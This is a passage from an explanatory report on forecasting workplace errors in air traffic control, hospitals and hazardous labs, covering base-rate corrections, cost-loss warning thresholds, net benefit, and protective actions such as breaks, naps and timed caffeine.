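Researchers often train models on equal numbers of errors and routine intervals because, when one group is far larger, the model tends to favour it. Problems arise when someone treats the resulting accuracy or probability as a prediction of how the model would perform at work.

If there is one error per 1,000 hours, which is within the range given in section 1, then one in 12,000 five-minute intervals contains an error. The balanced sample started with odds of 1 to 1, so correcting its probabilities means dividing the odds by about 12,000. The busy interval's probability then falls from 81% to about 1 in 2,700, and the quiet interval's falls from 19% to about 1 in 50,000. The busy interval still ranks higher, at 18 times the risk of the quiet one, but neither probability would justify calling in another controller.

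The researchers ran a wider test that shows the same thing in actual counts. They built a preliminary model for all altitudes from 48 errors and 48 routine samples, and it classified 78% of them correctly. They then applied it to 2,667 samples that it had not used:

| | Model predicted error | Model predicted routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error followed | 51 | 20 | 71 |
| Routine | 767 | 1,829 | 2,596 |
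| Total | 818 | 1,849 | 2,667 |

The model still found 72% of the errors, but only 51 of the 818 samples it flagged (6.2%) came before an error. Its overall accuracy was 71%, while labelling every sample as routine would have been 97% accurate.

Even this test was generous, because errors made up 2.7% of the samples. If errors occurred once per 1,000 hours, the same model would flag about 30% of all intervals, and only about one warning in 4,900 would be followed by an error.

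The later figures of 75% and 79% are also open to doubt. The researchers used all 119 errors to build the separate low- and high-altitude models, which left none for an independent test. The routine samples came from a little over six hours of recordings on three days in May 2003, while the errors were spread over 27 months. This overlap is better than comparing different years, but weather or seasonal traffic could still explain differences between the groups.

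The samples were also small for the number of predictors. Pfleiderer and colleagues criticised an earlier study of Atlanta's airspace for trying 28 predictors on 45 sectors, and cited a guideline of at least 40 cases per predictor for that kind of stepwise analysis. Their own low-altitude analysis, which used a different type of regression, began with six predictors and 80 samples, or about 13 per predictor. They judged this level of accuracy "unacceptable for most automation tools".

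I think their work is more useful as a guide to risky conditions than as a warning system. Crossing flight paths were the strongest predictor at both altitudes, even after the corrections. Airspace designers could use this finding to change routes or sector boundaries without knowing when the next error will happen.

### Forecasting traffic 45 minutes ahead

To give a supervisor hours of notice, a model based on the five minutes before an error would need forecasts of its inputs, such as how many flight paths will cross. In *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions*, Henderson, De Ath and Pepper (2026) attempted similar forecasts for London Middle Sector, where most aircraft are climbing from or descending to airports.

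They forecast the number of "relevant pairs", which are pairs of aircraft that a controller has to monitor or keep apart. Twenty aircraft on parallel routes might need little attention, while eight climbing and descending across each other's paths could need a lot.

The forecast has three steps. First, the software takes each aircraft's predicted arrival times along its route and assumes that the actual times will vary around them with a standard deviation of five minutes. From this it calculates the chance that the aircraft will be on each short leg of the route at a given moment. Next, it looks up how often two aircraft on a particular pair of legs had needed attention in 2024. Finally, it multiplies these numbers and adds up the results:

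Expected pairs = sum of (chance of an aircraft on leg i × chance of an aircraft on leg j × past share needing attention)

For example, if one aircraft has an 8% chance of being on a leg, another has a 5% chance of being on a crossing leg, and half of such pairs needed attention in the past, the pair adds 0.002 to the total. The chances are small because each leg is at most 10 nautical miles long. A jet covers that in little more than a minute, so with five minutes of uncertainty it could be on any of many legs.

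Henderson and colleagues tested the method on one day in May 2025, making a new forecast every minute from 06:00 to 16:00. They used a rank correlation to measure how well each forecast ordered the moments from least to most complex, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no tendency either way. At 45 minutes ahead, the correlation was 0.68 for their forecast and 0.55 for a forecast of the number of aircraft. The difference was statistically reliable for that day (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21).

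The new method did equally well forecasting 30 and 45 minutes ahead. The researchers want group supervisors to use it when they decide how to divide sectors and roster controllers. Forty-five minutes' warning might be enough to split a busy sector between two controllers, if the second is already in the building.

The comparison with traffic counts may exaggerate the improvement over current practice, because the researchers used a plain count of aircraft, while industry tools often adjust for known hotspots. The researchers also measured the "actual" number of relevant pairs with their own software filter, which two licensed controllers had helped to tune. The filter agreed well with the controllers' judgements on 50 traffic scenes (F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the filter it was based on). But the controllers made those judgements by correcting scenes in which software had already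 highlighted aircraft as relevant, and the highlighting could have influenced them.

The study didn't measure the controllers' workload or errors, so it can't show whether errors become more common as the number of relevant pairs rises, or by how much.

### What an AUC of 0.93 on synthetic data means

Rodrigues and Creen forecast incidents directly, using workload, weather, staffing, sector complexity and other inputs. They used synthetic records because operational data are sensitive. Their gradient boosting model achieved the AUC of 0.93 mentioned in section 1, compared with 0.86 for logistic regression.

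The best model's most influential inputs were controller workload, weather severity, sector complexity and staffing, which Rodrigues and Creen describe as consistent with human-factors theory. That agreement is weak evidence about real controllers, because the researchers designed the artificial data to reflect realistic relationships. Similarly, gradient boosting did better than logistic regression because it captured patterns in the artificial data that logistic regression missed, but the patterns in real traffic may be simpler or messier.

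Their results also include *average precision*, roughly the positive predictive value averaged over different levels of sensitivity. It was 0.61 for gradient boosting and 0.48 for logistic regression. So even in data made for the purpose, a model with an AUC of 0.93 would give many false warnings. If incidents were rarer, the average precision would fall further while the AUC could stay the same.

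Rodrigues and Creen varied the incident rate by 50% in each direction, and the models' ranking stayed the same. This check is useful, but incident rates can differ far more between a research sample and a working sector. In the FAA's data, the rate differed by a factor of 6,000 between a balanced sample and one error per 1,000 hours.

Synthetic data are still useful because they let developers find bugs, compare methods and share code without exposing anyone's records. Rodrigues and Creen accept that real validation needs operational logs, and warn that under-reporting could bias those logs. A controller who doesn't report a near miss adds a false "no error" to the training data, and if this happens more often in busy periods, the model will underestimate the risk of error at those times.

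### What the FAA's SMART tool forecasts

In September 2026, the FAA launched an AI traffic-planning tool that uses some of the same inputs as error-risk forecasts. The tool does not forecast error risk, though it is easily mistaken for one that does.

The fact sheet on the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning platform for air traffic control, airlines and other aircraft operators. The platform analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict traffic flows and "potential conflicts" before flights depart, then updates the forecasts during the day. Its stated goal is "zero delays at the start of the day".

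The conflicts in the fact sheet are mostly clashes between schedules, routes and available capacity, which lead to delays if planners find them too late. In air traffic control, "conflict" often means instead that two aircraft are on course to come too close.

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract in June, says that SMART and the larger traffic-management system it belongs to will help identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance". Flying reported that officials hoped to predict airspace conditions up to six months ahead. Travel Tomorrow reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke in April of software that would notify a controller an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict between flight paths.

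Recommendations from the tool now in use pass through several people. Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that specialists in Washington review the data and forward scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to follow them. Controllers are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

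SMART's roughly 200 data streams include controller staffing. A system that can detect heavy traffic approaching a short-staffed facility has two of the inputs for an error-risk forecast, but neither the fact sheet nor the June announcement mentions forecasting controllers' errors. The FAA expects that reducing congestion will lower controllers' workload, which could prevent some errors as a side effect of better planning.

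The early results are also about efficiency. The FAA reported that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. On 10 November, it announced that it was extending the tool to all 22 US centres that control high-altitude and long-distance traffic. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause the initial rollout and explain its safety testing and staff training. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centres* (Pope, 2026), the FAA did not answer those questions in its November announcement.

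To find out whether SMART affects errors, the FAA would need to compare losses of separation, rather than minutes and gallons saved, in similar traffic with and without it.

### Hospitals

Hospital forecasts also differ in how directly they predict errors. The Zürich model described in section 1 forecasts nursing workload 72 hours ahead. A ward with a heavy workload can still be safe if it has enough nurses, so predicting errors would also require the roster and evidence of how errors change when work exceeds staffing. Models of interruptions are similarly indirect, because an interruption can make a nurse lose track of a dose, but most interruptions don't lead to an error.

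A model for newborn intensive care predicts medication errors with an AUC of 0.92. Its usefulness depends on what it ranks. If it ranks babies by their risk over a whole stay, a pharmacist could use it to decide whose prescriptions to check first. A charge nurse deciding whether tonight's shift needs another nurse would need a ranking of shifts. A model can be very good at ranking babies and no help in ranking shifts, because some babies receive many more drugs than others, which gives staff more opportunities to make a mistake.

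A Greek model of errors in surgical care was 94.3% accurate, 7.8 percentage points better than the 86.5% accuracy of predicting "no error" every time.

In 1,000 cases with the same error rate, 135 would involve an error and the model would misclassify 57. If all 57 were missed errors, the model would catch only 78 of the 135, or 58%. If all 57 were false alarms, it would catch every error, and 135 of its 192 warnings, or 70%, would be right. Accuracy would be 94.3% either way, so a hospital considering the model would also need to know how many of its mistakes were missed errors and how many were false alarms.

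The model's use of length of stay may be a bigger problem, because hospitals know the final figure only at discharge, after any error has happened. An error can also lengthen the stay, for example when a patient needs a second operation. If the model uses the final figure, it could therefore be detecting the consequences of errors, much as the FAA's first model detected controllers' attempts to avoid errors.

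Length of stay would be a legitimate input if it meant the stay that doctors expected at admission, or the days the patient had already spent in hospital when the model made its forecast. If it meant the final length of stay, the 94.3% would measure how well the model recognises past errors from completed records. The developers could test this by removing the final length of stay, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy again.

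Developers can apply the same check to any input by recording when each piece of information became available and deleting everything later than the forecast. But hospital databases often store only the final value for each field, which staff may have corrected several times since the patient was on the ward.

### Searching past incidents for a new work plan

At a hazardous laboratory, much of the risk comes from the job itself. Before a crew opens a pipe or repairs electrical equipment, planners usually write down the steps, hazards and precautions. HARNESS, a system developed for US Department of Energy sites, uses a language model and records of past incidents to help planners identify what could go wrong.

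The system retrieves incident reports that resemble the new work plan. Such software often converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. This lets it find relevant reports even when the wording differs. For example, a plan to "replace a valve on a nitrogen line" might bring up an incident in which a worker "opened pressurised inert-gas piping". A language model can use the retrieved reports to describe possible hazards, and a safety expert reviews the result.

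This could give much more notice than any of the traffic models, because planners write plans before the work starts. It also helps them choose a specific protective action. A planner warned that a crew once isolated the wrong valve can add a check of the valve's label, but couldn't tell from a fatigue score of 68 what to change about the job.

But finding a similar incident does not show that an error is likely. Incident databases contain jobs that went wrong and usually leave out the thousands of similar jobs that went well. If the system finds five accidents involving nitrogen valves, the risk could be 5 in 10 or 5 in 50,000. This is a more extreme form of the balanced-sample problem, because the search includes no routine cases. Common jobs will also tend to have more past incidents, so they could look more dangerous simply because people do them more often.

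The evaluation of HARNESS was small, and a language model did part of the grading. Such a test can show whether the retrieved incidents seem relevant and whether the system's answers are clear and complete, and it is a quick way to compare versions during development. However, a language model may give answers high grades because they are fluent and plausible, and it may overlook the same hazards as the system it is grading. Even perfect grades would not show that the system warned about hazards the planners had missed.

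A stronger test would use old work plans. The developers could have the system assess plans that led to an incident and many more that didn't, giving it only the incidents recorded before each plan's date. Safety experts who didn't know the outcomes could judge whether each warning identified the actual hazard and whether the original plan already covered it. The test would show how often the system gives useful warnings and how many harmless jobs it would interrupt.

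## Deciding when a forecast becomes a warning

Managers have to choose the threshold at which a forecast becomes a warning. In section 1's example, errors occurred in 1% of periods and only about 7.5% of warnings were correct. When errors are rarer, an even larger share of warnings is false.

Suppose a control centre's staff make 10 errors in 10,000 staffed hours, a base rate of 0.1%. The model has 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

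Correct warnings: 10 × 0.70 = 7

False warnings: 9,990 × 0.10 = 999

Positive predictive value: 7 / 1,006 = 0.7%

The supervisor gets about 143 false warnings for each correct one.

### Why mostly false warnings can be worth acting on

Suppose the protective action is an hour of relief, which costs 1 unit and prevents 40% of the errors that would otherwise occur in that hour. Each error costs 500 units. If the probability of an error in a given hour is p, relief saves an average of p × 0.4 × 500, or 200p, units. Relief is therefore worth providing when p is above 1/200, or 0.5%.

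The 1,006 warnings have an average probability of 0.7%, so acting on all of them produces a net gain. But a stricter threshold does better:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Warnings (and cost of relief) | 1,006 | 206 |
| Errors warned about | 7 | 6 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Saving from prevented errors | 1,400 | 1,200 |
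| Net gain | 394 | 994 |

The stricter threshold gains two and a half times as much as the looser one, with a fifth of the warnings. The looser threshold adds 800 warnings but catches just one more error, a rate of 0.125%. Relief in those hours costs 800 units and saves 200. The average error rate across all the looser threshold's warnings, 0.7%, doesn't show this loss, so managers should check the rate just above a threshold as well as the average.

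Four errors still happen in hours without a warning, so the supervisor can't assume those hours are safe. Providing relief every hour would cover all 10 errors, but it would cost 10,000 units to save 2,000.

The cost of 1 unit has to include wages, the risk added by the handover when someone is relieved, and the strain that false warnings put on the people who receive them.

### The cost-loss rule

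The general rule is to act when:

p ≥ C / (e × L)

C is the cost of the action, L is the loss from an error, and e is the share of errors that the action prevents. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to decide when the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec should send crews to remove ice from power lines.

This is a version of the *cost-loss rule*, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. The simplest version leaves out e and so assumes that the action always works. In the worked example, leaving out e would lower the threshold from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the centre would pay for relief in many hours when relief wasn't worth the cost.

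*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the simple version and also calculates *relative economic value*, which is a forecast's gain as a share of a perfect forecast's gain. Both gains are measured against the cheaper of always acting and never acting. In the worked example, never acting is cheaper. Acting on a perfect forecast would cost 10 units for 10 hours of relief and save 2,000 units, a net gain of 1,990. The stricter threshold achieves 50% of that gain and the looser one 20%.

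The cost-loss rule assumes that the forecast probability is right and that managers know the cost of the action, how well it works and the loss from an error. It also treats each hour as a separate decision, as if providing relief at 02:00 didn't affect whether anyone is available at 04:00.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually evaluate warnings with *decision curve analysis*, which calculates a model's *net benefit* at each threshold t:

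Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of correct warnings, FP the number of false ones and n the number of periods. The fraction t/(1 − t) converts false warnings into the same units as correct ones. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that choosing a threshold t of 10% means accepting nine false positives for each true one.

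At the worked example's break-even point of 0.5%, one correct warning is worth 199 false ones:

Looser: (7 − 999/199) / 10,000 = 0.00020

Stricter: (6 − 200/199) / 10,000 = 0.00050

The stricter threshold has the same net benefit as five correct warnings and no false ones in 10,000 hours. A correct warning is worth 199 units here (200 saved minus 1 for relief), so both give a net gain of about 994 units.

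Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that a model's net benefit is positive exactly when its positive predictive value is higher than the threshold t. The model does better than warning all the time exactly when the error rate in the hours without a warning is below t. A safety manager can check both conditions from a table of counts.

Net benefit can be calculated without stating the harms and benefits of acting on a forecast, but the threshold must already reflect them. Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of a specific action. Millard and colleagues also assume that the event is as common in the test data as it will be in use. Net benefit would look far better on the FAA's balanced samples than it would at work.

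Rodrigues and Creen used decision curve analysis on their synthetic air traffic data. Net benefit peaked at about 0.015 at a threshold of 7% and stopped improving above about 25%. They concluded that the model might prevent 10 to 15 accidents per 1,000 controller sessions without adding false alarms. A net benefit of 0.015 doesn't show this, because 25 correct warnings and 133 false ones per 1,000 sessions would give the same figure at a 7% threshold. The formula also counts every error the model warned about, whether or not the supervisor could prevent it.

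### When the probabilities are wrong

Both methods can recommend the wrong action if the model is poorly calibrated. If a model doubles every risk, an hour with a true probability of 0.3% appears as 0.6%, and the supervisor pays for relief that isn't worth it. If it halves every risk, the supervisor doesn't provide relief for some hours that need it, as section 1 showed.

Hoessly explains that overestimating risk can make a model worse than never warning, especially when the threshold is above the base rate, while underestimating it can make a model worse than always warning, especially when the threshold is below the base rate. For rare operational errors, the threshold will usually be above the base rate (0.5% versus 0.1% in the worked example), so overestimating risk is the bigger danger.

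Forecasts from a model built on a balanced sample can greatly exaggerate risk if they aren't corrected. The FAA's low-altitude model initially put even a quiet interval far above a 0.5% threshold, although the corrected risk is well below that threshold even for a busy interval.

If the model ranks hours well, managers can choose a threshold without relying on its stated probabilities. They can sort past hours by score, work down the list in batches and stop when the observed error rate falls below 0.5%. However, these rates are very uncertain because errors are rare. The looser threshold's extra 800 warnings caught one error and would have needed to catch four to break even. A count of one is statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from almost zero to about 5.6, so even 10,000 hours of records are too few to show which of the two thresholds is better. Hoessly recommends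 showing this uncertainty alongside net benefit, for example by recalculating net benefit on many random resamples of the data.

### When relief staff run out

If the centre can cover only 100 of the 206 warned hours, it should rank the hours by risk and warn about the top 100. Even with enough staff to cover 1,000 hours, it should warn only about those above the break-even probability. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* takes a similar approach in palliative care, setting the threshold by the number of alerts staff want to receive.

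A fixed quota of warnings for each shift would work poorly, because it would use up relief on quiet nights and leave too little for bad ones. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, compares two policies that adjust to the analysts' workload. One flags the top share of recent payments, and the other uses a probability threshold. With half the usual analysts, the loss share was 0.40 under the top-share policy and 0.31 under the threshold policy. The top-share policy did better only when the scoring model broke down.

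Too many warnings can also keep help from the people who need it most. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated a physician assistant who covers 200 patients and can check between 10 and 100 of them for sepsis in a shift. The assistant checks patients first-come, first-served, so low-risk patients can take the places of high-risk ones. Thresholds that ignored the limit on checks lost up to 40% of the timely treatment that the best threshold achieved.

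The limit on how many patients staff can check can change which model is better. Chan and colleagues compared two sepsis models, with AUCs of 0.826 and 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC helped up to 22.8% more sepsis patients get timely treatment. AUC measures ranking across every possible threshold, but a hospital with few staff uses only some of them. The patient data came from eight New York hospitals, but a clinical colleague estimated how often an alert would lead to a check, so the percentages might not hold on a real ward.

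Acting on only a few forecasts a day can still achieve a lot. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated a Stanford hospital service that used a mortality forecast to decide which patients to offer a conversation about their wishes for future care. The service admitted about nine patients a day. One conversation a day achieved almost half of the best-case benefit, and five a day achieved nearly all of it.

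A backup option can also help when capacity is short. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, looked at a hypothetical hospital with three free intensive care beds. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of the benefit lost to the shortage, but made false alarms more harmful. A control centre could use its on-site relief first and then call people in from home. If a call-in costs 4 units and works as well as on-site relief, the threshold for making one is 4/200, or 2%.

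Staff may also refuse to work with a system that is usually wrong. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) therefore evaluates hospital alerts with both a maximum number of alerts and a minimum positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It cites a survey of critical care physicians in South Korea, in which the median minimum was 28.5%. Air traffic controllers have asked for 90% confidence.

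In the worked example, making 28.5% of warnings correct without losing sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.85%. It would be more realistic to raise the threshold until the system gave only seven warnings, two of them correct. The net gain would fall from 994 units to 393, but the higher threshold might still be better if supervisors would act on all seven warnings and on fewer than 40% of the original 206.

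### Warning early or warning accurately

Forecasts usually become more accurate as the period of risk approaches, but fewer protective actions are still possible. Suppose the stricter threshold's warnings arrive five hours ahead, when relief can prevent 40% of errors. A forecast one hour ahead might have 80% sensitivity with the same specificity, but if the supervisor can then prevent only 15% of errors, it is worth less:

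Five hours ahead: 6 × 0.40 × 500 − 206 = 994

One hour ahead: 8 × 0.15 × 500 − 208 = 392

Slow actions lose value in a similar way. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, patients often went home before staff finished the conversation. When the conversation took an average of two days to complete, the benefit fell to about 75% of the best case, and at four days it fell to 62.5%.

Accepting more false warnings can buy time, because a rising forecast crosses a low threshold sooner. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measures this in financial markets, using three limits on false alerts for each security:

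| Target false alerts a year | Actual false alerts a year | Events caught | Median lead time (trading days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 11.5% | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 24.1% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 42.5% | 6.5 |

Most of the benefit came from catching more events, while the lead time grew by only about a day. The number of false alerts also missed its target because the researchers set the thresholds on earlier data and left them unchanged. For the same reason, a workplace would need to keep counting its warnings after launch.

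Forecasting a longer window can make a model look more accurate. Bodnar and colleagues found it hard to predict the exact hour when ice would form on power lines, with F1 scores of about 0.40 to 0.45 over the first day, but their forecasts were more accurate for six-hour windows. A longer window is useful if one action protects all of it, such as sending a de-icing crew or postponing a risky track handover.

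Using a longer forecast window helps much less if the cost of relief grows with the window. Eight hours with a 0.1% risk each have a combined risk of about 0.8%. Relief for all eight hours costs 8 units, which raises the break-even probability from 0.5% for one hour to 4% for the window, so the combined risk is still too low to justify relief.

### Tiers and the Early Warning Index

A single threshold allows only two choices, but supervisors often have less costly options than full relief. Suppose a second person can check the signaller's work at a cost of 0.1 units and prevent 10% of errors. The check is worthwhile when the risk of error is above 0.1/(0.1 × 500), or 0.2%. Moving from a check to relief costs another 0.9 units and prevents another 30% of errors, so relief is worthwhile above 0.9/(0.3 × 500), or 0.6%. The relief threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.6% because the check already prevents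 some of the errors.

Tiers can also separate preparation from action. Bodnar and colleagues propose a "watch" tier before the tier that sends out a crew. They also suggest *hysteresis*, which usually means setting a lower threshold for ending an alert than for starting one, so that small changes in the forecast don't send a crew out and immediately call it back.

The Early Warning Index is a three-tier hospital system that forecasts a harm, patient deterioration, rather than staff errors. Bertsimas, Ma and colleagues built it with the US hospital group Hartford HealthCare, using records from 18,633 patients, and describe it in *Early Warning Index for Patient Deteriorations in Hospitals* (2025). At 08:00 each day, before doctors start their rounds, the system estimates each patient's risk of dying, entering intensive care or needing an emergency response team in the next 24 hours. Its AUC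 is about 0.80.

| Tier | Risk in the next 24 hours | Or rise since the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Above 12% | 6 percentage points |
| Yellow | Above 3% | 1.5 percentage points |
| White | All other patients | |

The team set these thresholds by trying different values in practice and adjusting them using daily feedback from doctors, until the people monitoring the forecasts agreed on them.

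The doctors also found problems that accuracy scores would have missed. The system repeatedly gave high-risk alerts for patients with "do not resuscitate" orders. Those patients may well have been at high risk, but they had chosen to limit the care an alert could lead to. In the cost-loss rule, p may well have been high, but e was low.

Bertsimas and colleagues report 84.6% sensitivity, 55.7% specificity and a positive predictive value of 15.4% at a cut-off of 6%. They call this the medium-risk threshold, but the dashboard uses 3%, so these figures don't apply to the yellow tier that doctors see. The figures imply that about 9% of patients deteriorated each day and that the 6% cut-off flagged nearly half of all patients. The 3% cut-off must flag at least as many, so the yellow tier works better for ordering the morning round than as an alarm. The paper doesn't report whether patients did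 better when doctors used the dashboard.

### Who sets the costs

The person who chooses the threshold may not bear the consequences. A manager who pays for relief staff but not for accidents has a reason to set it too high, and a vendor that fears blame for a missed error has a reason to set it too low. The choice should therefore involve the people who pay for the action, those who carry it out and those an error could harm. The flood example in *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) uses community consultation to compare how bad a missed flood and a false alarm would be. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

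Organisations rarely write these costs down. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) reports finding no weather-related decision explicitly expressed as a cost function. When researchers do choose numbers, they often use whatever is easiest to measure. Jung and colleagues used healthcare spending, but acknowledged that it didn't capture the real goal of giving patients the care they wanted.

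When errors can kill, every threshold implies a price on a life, whether or not anyone states it. This is the usual reply to the more basic objection that nobody can set such a price. Suppose an hour of relief costs £300 and prevents 40% of errors, and a centre provides it only when the risk of an error is above 0.5%. The centre is then valuing each error prevented at £300/(0.4 × 0.005), or £150,000. If one error in 100 kills someone and the other consequences are minor, that implies £15 million per death. Raising the threshold to 2% would lower the figure to £3.75 million. The doctors who agreed on the Early Warning Index's 3% threshold made a similar trade, accepting up to about 32 unnecessary alerts to find one more patient who would deteriorate.

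I think this reply is right about the arithmetic but doesn't fully answer the objection. A threshold may reflect a staff shortage or a guess, in which case the implied price isn't anyone's considered view of what a life is worth. People may also have a right to some protection whatever it costs, such as a limit on working hours. The cost-loss rule can then help decide what to do beyond that minimum. Calculating the implied price is still useful, because a board that would never approve £3.75 million per death as a policy might approve a 2% threshold without noticing that the two are equivalent.

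People also don't need to agree on exactly what an error costs. In the worked example, the stricter threshold is better than both the looser one and no warnings at all if an error costs between 86 and 2,000 units. A union that puts the cost at 1,800 and a finance director who puts it at 100 should choose the same threshold. If the union put it at 3,000, it would favour the looser threshold, and the two sides would have to settle what an error costs.

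## Who receives the warning and what they can do

When a forecast crosses the threshold, the warning can go to the worker at risk, the shift supervisor, or the planner who builds the roster and schedules the work. Each has some information the model lacks, and each has different ways to respond to the risk.

Workers know how they feel and what happened at home. The signaller in section 1, for example, might be unwell or have taken a nap that the wristband missed. Workers can drink coffee, ask for a break or ask a colleague to check their work, but they usually can't leave the position or reschedule a track handover. Some will keep quiet because they don't want to leave colleagues short-handed or fear that admitting tiredness will count against them. Tired people also tend to underestimate how impaired they are.

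Supervisors know who is experienced, who is still training and which jobs can wait. They can swap people, order a break or postpone work, unless they have no spare staff or are under pressure to keep traffic moving. SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025), from a European research project, describes this role in air traffic control. A tool shows the supervisor several ways to divide the airspace among the controllers on duty. The supervisor weighs them against the latest weather, airline preferences and their own judgement, and can approve, change or reject a proposal.

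Planners know about leave, qualifications and future engineering work. They can add staff or move a job to another night, which a supervisor often can't. But they work days ahead, before anyone knows how the signaller will sleep, and have probably gone home by 22:00 on the night itself. Union agreements may also limit changes to a published roster.

If all three receive the same warning, each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. It makes more sense to send each forecast to the person who can still act on it, and to make one person responsible for deciding how to respond. During a shift, the supervisor should usually make that decision, even if the worker sees the warning too.

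### Protective actions and the evidence for them

The lead times below are rough, because they depend on the site and on who is already in the building.

| Protective action | Notice it needs | Who can arrange it | What the best evidence measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break or swap with someone on site | Minutes | Supervisor | Injuries |
| Second checker | Minutes to an hour | Worker or supervisor | Medication errors, with no clear benefit |
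| Timed caffeine | About an hour | Worker | Mostly alertness |
| Splitting an air traffic sector | 30 to 60 minutes | Supervisor | Supervisors' choices |
| Planned nap | One to three hours | Supervisor | Reaction time and sleepiness |
| Moving a delicate task | Hours | Supervisor or planner | Predicted alertness |
| Reducing traffic | Hours | Supervisor or planner | Past errors in heavier traffic |
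| Extra staff | Hours to days | Planner | Serious medical errors |

The strongest evidence on errors concerns long shifts. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial at a Boston hospital that compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with one that had shorter shifts. Junior doctors made serious errors 36% more often on the traditional schedule. Shortening shifts is a decision for planners, because the hospital has to find more people to cover the same hours.

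The evidence for breaks is less direct. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, studied injuries at an industrial plant where people worked two hours between breaks. Injuries were about twice as frequent in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. The researchers didn't assign breaks at random, but risk rose steadily between breaks, as one would expect if breaks help.

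A second checker may not reduce errors, because the second person may simply trust the first. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little evidence that two people make fewer errors than one. Section 4's example assumed that a check prevents 10% of errors, but any such figure is a guess until a site has counted its errors with and without checks.

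There is good evidence that naps improve alertness. In a NASA study, *Crew Factors in Flight Operations IX* (1994), Rosekind, Graeber and colleagues gave long-haul pilots 40 minutes to rest in their seats during the cruise. The pilots slept for about 26 minutes on average, and later in the flight they reacted faster and showed fewer signs of sleepiness than pilots who had no rest period. The study did not show that they made fewer flying errors.

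A nap also has to end early enough for the grogginess to fade. Someone who wakes from deep sleep still scores 2.2 points lower after an hour, according to the SAFTE equation in section 2. A signaller with a handover at 03:30 should therefore be awake by about 02:30.

Moving the task to another time can help even if nobody sleeps more. The same equations predict a score of 77 at 01:00 for the person in section 2's example, compared with 68 at 04:00. This is only a gain in predicted alertness, but the move also takes the most dangerous job out of the worst hours, whoever is on duty.

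The best available figures for traffic come from the FAA's low-altitude model in section 3. Removing one pair of crossing flight paths would cut the odds of a controller error by about two-thirds, if the crossing itself causes the extra risk. Splitting a sector may have a drawback, because it adds handoffs, which also raised the odds of an error in that model. A split probably still helps when one controller has too much to do, but it could slightly raise the risk in a moderately busy sector.

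### Planning caffeine with 2B-Alert

Using caffeine is the one step a worker can usually take alone, and the 2B-Alert website can plan the intake. Reifman and colleagues explain that the user enters a sleep schedule and the hours when they most need to be alert. The user can also set the slowest acceptable reaction time (300 milliseconds by default) and a daily caffeine limit (400 mg by default). The software then searches for the smallest amount of caffeine that meets the reaction-time target. If no plan within the caffeine limit meets it, the website gives the best one it can find.

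Each dose in the plan must be 100, 200 or 300 mg, taken on the hour and at least two hours after the previous one. Caffeine in the blood must never rise above the peak from a single 400 mg dose.

For someone who sleeps from 01:00 to 06:00 and needs to be alert from 08:00 to 16:00, the website recommends:

| Day | 07:00 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 mg | None |
| 2 | 200 mg | None |
| 3 and 4 | 200 mg | 100 mg |

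The dose rises because the lost sleep accumulates.

Reifman and colleagues compared these plans with the US Army's caffeine guidelines in four simulated schedules. The website's plans improved average alertness during the critical hours by 36% to 94% and reduced the worst impairment by 31% to 71%, with the same amount of caffeine or less. In the night-shift simulation, both plans used 1,000 mg over five nights, so the improvement came entirely from how the website distributed the doses.

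But the researchers used the same kind of model to choose the doses and to judge the results, so the comparison shows that the optimiser works but doesn't show that real workers would gain as much. None of the four limits protects the next sleep, so a night worker who took a late dose might sleep badly and start the following shift in a worse state. Both plans for a 30-hour stretch without sleep used 800 mg, twice the website's default daily limit.

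There is little direct evidence on whether caffeine reduces errors in shift workers. Ker, Edwards and colleagues (2010) found 13 trials for their review *Caffeine for the prevention of injuries and errors in shift workers*. Only two measured errors and none measured injuries. The rest tested things like memory and attention.

### SafeOPS and the 90% demand

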